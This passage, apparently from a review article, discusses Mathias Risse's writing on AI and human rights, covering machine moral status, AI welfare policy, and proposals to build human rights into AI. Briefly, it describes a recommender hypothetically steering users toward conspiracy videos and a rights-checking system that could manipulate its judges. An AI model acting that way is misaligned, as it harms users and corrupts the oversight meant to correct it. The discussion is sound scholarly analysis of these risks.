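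Risse also mentions John Searle's objection to functionalism. Searle imagines sitting in a room and answering messages in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. People outside think he knows Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Risse leaves this debate aside, although it matters a lot for chatbots, whose fluent conversation is the kind of evidence of understanding that Searle distrusted.

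Risse shows that none of these theories rules out moral status for machines. His further claim that such status is "quite plausible" needs more support. Perhaps a soul could inhabit a computer, but that possibility is no reason to expect that one will. Functionalism does justify a prediction, but only about machines that reproduce the right functions, and there is no agreement on which functions those are.

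### The cost of being wrong

Risse notes that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden denied that machines could ever be moral, and therefore responsible, agents. She also thought that giving people machines as companions or carers was an affront to human dignity. Even if she was right on both points, it would not follow that machines have no moral status. People can wrong babies, even though babies are not responsible for what they do. And the harm to a lonely patient left with a robot is done to the patient, so it doesn't show whether the robot has moral status.

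*Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) makes a better argument than Risse's for the possibility of machine rights. If two beings deserve different moral consideration, they must differ in some relevant way. Some possible AI systems would not differ from humans in any relevant way, so they would deserve similar consideration. The argument does not depend on whether the relevant feature is the ability to suffer, rational choice or something else, so it cannot identify which machines qualify.

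Misjudging whether machines deserve rights could be terrible in either direction. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine rescuers who let five people die in a fire to save six robots that turn out to feel nothing. If people deny rights to machines that deserve them, they may be committing slavery or murder. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore recommend that developers avoid creating AI systems whose claim to human-level consideration is unclear. They also warn against building machines that deserve such consideration but are happy to sacrifice themselves for their owners, because the machines' cheerfulness would make the arrangement look harmless.

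The advice is sensible but hard to follow. Experts disagree so widely about consciousness that a cautious company might have to stop long before building anything most of them would consider conscious. Schwitzgebel and Garza assume that society can do without human-grade AI, but a company whose competitors are building more capable systems will not feel free to wait.

### What laboratories and legislators have done

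Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will be conscious or have morally significant agency in the near future. They urged companies to assess their systems for signs of both and to prepare policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it enabled two of its models to end conversations with persistently abusive users, though it stressed that it was uncertain whether the models had any moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued the same month that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious, partly because people would campaign for their rights.

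Letting a chatbot leave a conversation is an easy precaution to defend because it requires very little sacrifice. It doesn't show what a company would do if respecting a model's interests meant giving up a profitable product. Asking the models about their interests doesn't help much, since they learned to talk about feelings from text that humans wrote.

Legislators have mostly dealt with legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause, but the Commission did not propose such a status. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient, although a legislature cannot settle by vote whether they are. Idaho's law denies personhood to animals as well, yet the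 state punishes cruelty to them. A government could likewise protect machines from mistreatment without making them legal persons.

### From moral status to membership

Risse returned to these questions in *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023). He borrows the physicist Max Tegmark's term "Life 3.0" for beings that can redesign their own minds and bodies, and asks what political place they should have. If they arrive slowly and fairly peacefully, humans will have time to consider which machines have moral status and whether this entitles them to political membership. If an intelligence explosion produces them suddenly, the more pressing question may be what status they grant to humans. Risse proposes a new human right for a world with such beings, the right to exercise human intelligence, so that people do not lose their say over their own lives to cleverer machines.

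Separating moral status from membership is an improvement on the 2018 paper, in which Risse suggested that the UDHR might eventually apply to some machines. Not all of the UDHR's articles would suit them. A machine that could suffer would have a strong claim to Article 5's protection from torture, but would probably not need the food and medical care covered by Article 25. Equal voting rights under Article 21 would be dangerous, because the machine's owner could make a million copies of it before an election.

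Risse also argued in the 2019 follow-up that societies will integrate machines more smoothly if they first treat their human members justly. He illustrates the danger of failing to do so with the film *Extinction* (2018), in which human crowds chant "you will not replace us" at androids. The worry is reasonable, because people who have lost their livelihoods to machines are unlikely to vote for the machines' rights, however good the philosophical case.

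## Human rights as values for AI and as a link between present and future concerns

Risse responds to the problem of value alignment by proposing to build human rights into AI systems from the start, without waiting to learn whether a superintelligence would be moral. He points to the UN Guiding Principles, which he thinks already apply to AI, to the substantial support for human rights worldwide, and to the ways people in many countries have adapted these rights to their own circumstances.

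Some AI researchers accept human rights too. Asilomar Principle 11 lists "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity" among the values AI should respect. Under two other Asilomar principles, which concern harms that are possible today, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and a human should be able to check the reasoning of any system involved in a court's decision.

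Principle 11 supports Risse's argument less than it seems to. It lists rights alongside cultural diversity without specifying which should prevail when a custom violates a right, and it provides no way for an injured person to complain. Risse himself observes that efforts of this kind had so far made no connection with the Guiding Principles or the human-rights movement.

### Whose values?

Risse acknowledges that some people in AI consider it ethical imperialism to build human rights into machines and would rather have AI systems crowd-source values from people all over the world. He also expects China to be a leading producer of AI and to have little interest in aligning it with human rights. Ideally, all designers would adopt the same solution, but he sees little hope of that. He thinks designers elsewhere should build in human rights anyway.

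A majority may want to persecute a minority, which is a weakness of crowd-sourcing, and human rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. But crowd-sourcing can also produce principles that support human rights. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to choose. One of the published principles favours the response that best respects human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment (Anthropic, 2023). Since the participants were all American, this does little to answer the charge of imperialism.

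Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, answer the charge of imperialism more directly. The committee that drafted the UDHR included representatives from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union. Western governments have sometimes used human rights for their own ends, but anti-colonial movements have also used them to resist outside interference. The movements' use of rights is the best reply to the charge, because it shows people claiming them against the supposed imperialists. It doesn't settle hard cases, since two governments can both endorse free expression and disagree about blasphemy. Prabhakaran and colleagues also concede that rights may not adequately cover collective goods or distributive justice. They consider respect for human rights necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient.

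Iason Gabriel of DeepMind argued in 2020 that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept, rather than try to identify the true morality. Risse thought more was necessary. He writes that insisting on human rights presupposes that certain philosophical debates are over and that universal values exist. But a Catholic and an atheist can both support a ban on torture without settling those debates.

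### Predicting what a court would decide

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, turn the idea into a machine learning task. They use only negative human rights, which protect people from interference and include the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. They see no reason why every AI system should have to provide health care or pensions, and expect governments to agree more readily on negative rights.

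A phrase such as "security of person" is too vague to program. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore define behaviour as respecting human rights if a court or similar body would judge that it does. An AI system would predict the verdict on each plan before acting and discard plans that were too risky. It could learn to predict verdicts from past cases, statutes and the ratings of human supervisors.

Bajgar and Horenovsky give the example of an algorithm that recommends links to get as many clicks as possible. It evaluates a plan to show a user conspiracy videos, because people who believe in conspiracies are more predictable and it can then feed them more of the same. Bajgar and Horenovsky described this plan to GPT-3, an early large language model, and its answer was that the plan violated the right to freedom of thought.

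In a full system, the prediction would be a probability. Let *R* be the largest reward the algorithm can earn from its task, and *p* the level of risk of a violation that no reward should justify. The penalty for a violation is then *R*/*p*. Suppose the algorithm can earn at most 100 points and *p* is 1 in 10,000. The penalty is then a million points. If the conspiracy plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of violating a right, its expected penalty is 1,000 points, which is more than the algorithm could earn from any number of clicks. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected penalty is 10 points, and the algorithm would choose the plan only if it earned over 10 points more than a harmless alternative.

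A court might well disagree with GPT-3, since newspapers and advertisers also try to influence what people think. Bajgar and Horenovsky say the model's ability to make such judgements was not robust. Programs that forecast European Court of Human Rights rulings did much worse when given summaries written before the judgment, and a recommendation algorithm would have to make its forecast before anything had happened.

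Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge several limits of their proposal. It specifies what a system should avoid but not what useful things it should do, it leaves out military AI, and it is a framework for technical work rather than a finished method. Governments might also weaken the list of rights while negotiating a treaty. The most serious problem is that a system rewarded for favourable verdicts has an incentive to manipulate the judges. One remedy they suggest is to decide at random whether the system carries out a plan. When it doesn't, later judges could assess its description of the plan without having been influenced by the plan itself. They still regard manipulation as one of the main open problems.

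They are more optimistic than Risse about countries like China, arguing that even authoritarian governments don't want AI violating rights on its own in their streets. That is plausible for a robot that attacks pedestrians, but not for cameras the government installed to track dissidents. Privacy and free expression are negative rights too, yet a treaty limited to what every government accepts might omit them. It would also omit the positive rights to work and social security, which people would need if the economy no longer required their labor. Seeking wide agreement could therefore mean giving up much of Risse's agenda.

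### Human rights in Claude's constitutions

Anthropic drew on the UDHR for its 2023 "constitution" for Claude, a list of principles that the model used during training to criticize and revise its own answers. One principle, which echoes Article 1, was to choose the answer that most encouraged freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI constitution to promote ethical behavior and development* that principles like those in the UDHR had broad agreement and came from a participatory process.

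In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document about how Claude should behave and why. According to Fortune (2026), the company wanted its models to exercise judgement in new situations instead of mechanically following specific rules. The new constitution is no longer a list of principles borrowed from the UDHR, but it keeps much of the UDHR's content, since the many considerations Claude should weigh include privacy, equal treatment and political freedom.

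Kaplan's reasons for using the UDHR were close to Risse's, so Risse was right that engineers would find it a convenient source of values. But a human right is also a claim that a person can make against someone else. Nobody can sue under Claude's constitution, and Anthropic could replace the 2023 list without asking anyone outside the company, so the access to remedy that Risse wanted has to come from law.

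### Two camps in AI research

Human rights might also connect researchers who study AI's present harms with those who worry about far more capable systems. Several papers from around the time of Risse's article tried to reconcile these groups. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls them presentists and futurists. He proposes that they unite as "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, unlike people who pursue it for its intellectual interest. They could promote research and policies that would improve any AI system, present or future. Baum also points out that both sides appeal to equality. Presentists oppose racial bias because people are equal, and many futurists care about later generations because they think future lives count equally.

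Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that those working on near-term concerns and those working on long-term ones have practical reasons to pay attention to each other. Today's policies and collaborations could affect what happens in the long run, and people dealing with immediate problems could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the stronger claim that present harms could worsen threats to humanity's survival. Disinformation, for instance, could leave a country less able to respond to a deadly pandemic.

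Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. The idea comes from constitutional law and suits urgent problems where the deeper disagreement won't be resolved soon. One person might support a law against AI disinformation to protect the next election, and another because a confused society would handle advanced AI badly. Stix and Maas also suggest cooperation on military AI, on norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and on limiting covert influence over citizens.

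They cite the UDHR as an agreement of this kind. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's discussions of human rights in the 1940s, recalled a colleague saying that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked why. Stix and Maas warn, however, that vague wording can hide a disagreement rather than avoid it. Asilomar Principle 11 has this defect. A law requiring an independent check of parole software would be a better basis for cooperation, because both groups could tell whether a government had complied.

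Risse puts parole algorithms and superintelligence on the same agenda because both affect human rights. He asks the human-rights movement and AI engineers to cooperate, but does not offer a theory of how to unite the camps concerned with present and future harms. Bajgar and Horenovsky go further and suggest human rights as the basis for the agreement that Stix and Maas want. The paper by Prabhakaran and colleagues is a small precedent, since it brought together Gabriel, who writes about aligning advanced AI, and Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the movement concerned with existential risk.

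### What Risse's three horizons merge

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, doubt that researchers form two camps. They argue that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four things: how capable the AI is, when its effects occur, and how certain and how extreme those effects are. Each is a matter of degree. The table applies these dimensions to four of Risse's concerns.

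| Concern | Capability | Timing of effects | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased parole scores | Current | Now, possibly lasting generations | Fairly high | Grave for the people affected |
| Unequal ownership of data | Current | Over decades | Moderate | Could affect a whole society |
| People the economy no longer needs | More advanced | Probably by the late 2080s, Risse thinks | Low | Millions of people |
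| A superintelligence with bad goals | Far more advanced | Unknown | Very low | Possibly everyone |

Risse's "short term" covers harms that are already happening, but their effects may last much longer. A prisoner who is wrongly denied parole may lose years of income, and his children may grow up poorer. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect such lasting effects of current AI, and a reader who took Risse's labels literally could neglect them too.

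Risse's long term has a different problem because it begins when machines may have moral status, which none of the four dimensions measures. A machine that could suffer might be neither very capable nor dangerous. Risse therefore combines two separate questions, what people might do to machines and what superintelligent machines might do to people. The first could become urgent while the second was still remote.

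### Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harm?

Critics of an agenda like Risse's fear that its most dramatic item, the singularity, will draw attention away from the rest. Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford wrote in 2016 that worrying about the singularity distracted from sexism and racism in existing systems. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, likewise urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

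Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk makes the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various risks and benefits of AI.

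Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the second study, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. No such drop appeared in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. In every group in that study, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

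This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or lost jobs. But participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effects on funding and regulation as an open question.

The claim about funding needs its own evidence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that ChatGPT may have increased both investment in AI and fear of it. If so, the fear may not have caused the investment, let alone drawn attention away from current harms. To show that it did distract from those harms, a critic would need evidence that funders or regulators would have done more about them without it.

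People who want action on extreme risks may have reason to talk about ordinary ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about harms closer to people's own lives, such as losing a job, raised concern more than messages about extinction.

Experts' worries don't divide neatly into two groups either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, followed by centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Risse had raised versions of all three in 2018.

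### How separate are the researchers?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify each paper as safety, ethics or mixed, and only 9.5% were mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

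The gap is real, but their description of it as a schism is too strong. By their own classification, 51% of those authors had a mixed record. They also emphasize that a few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration arises because some academics have many more co-authors than others.

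Co-authorship links are better evidence of separation. Of all pairs of safety and ethics authors, 16.9% were within five steps of each other through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were assigned at random. None of this shows that either field took money or attention from the other. The study also omits journals, and therefore most research in law and philosophy, the fields Risse works in.

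### The article's influence

Risse's article has had little visible influence on this debate. Baum's paper appeared online in 2017, before Risse's was available. Prunkl and Whittlestone, Stix and Maas, and Roytburg and Miller don't cite Risse. Bajgar and Horenovsky cite him in only one sentence, where they say that he and Gabriel saw the long-term value of human rights but didn't connect them to technical solutions. They credit Gabriel, not Risse, with the view closest to their own. James Dawes wrote the fullest response to Risse, in the same human-rights journal that published the original article.
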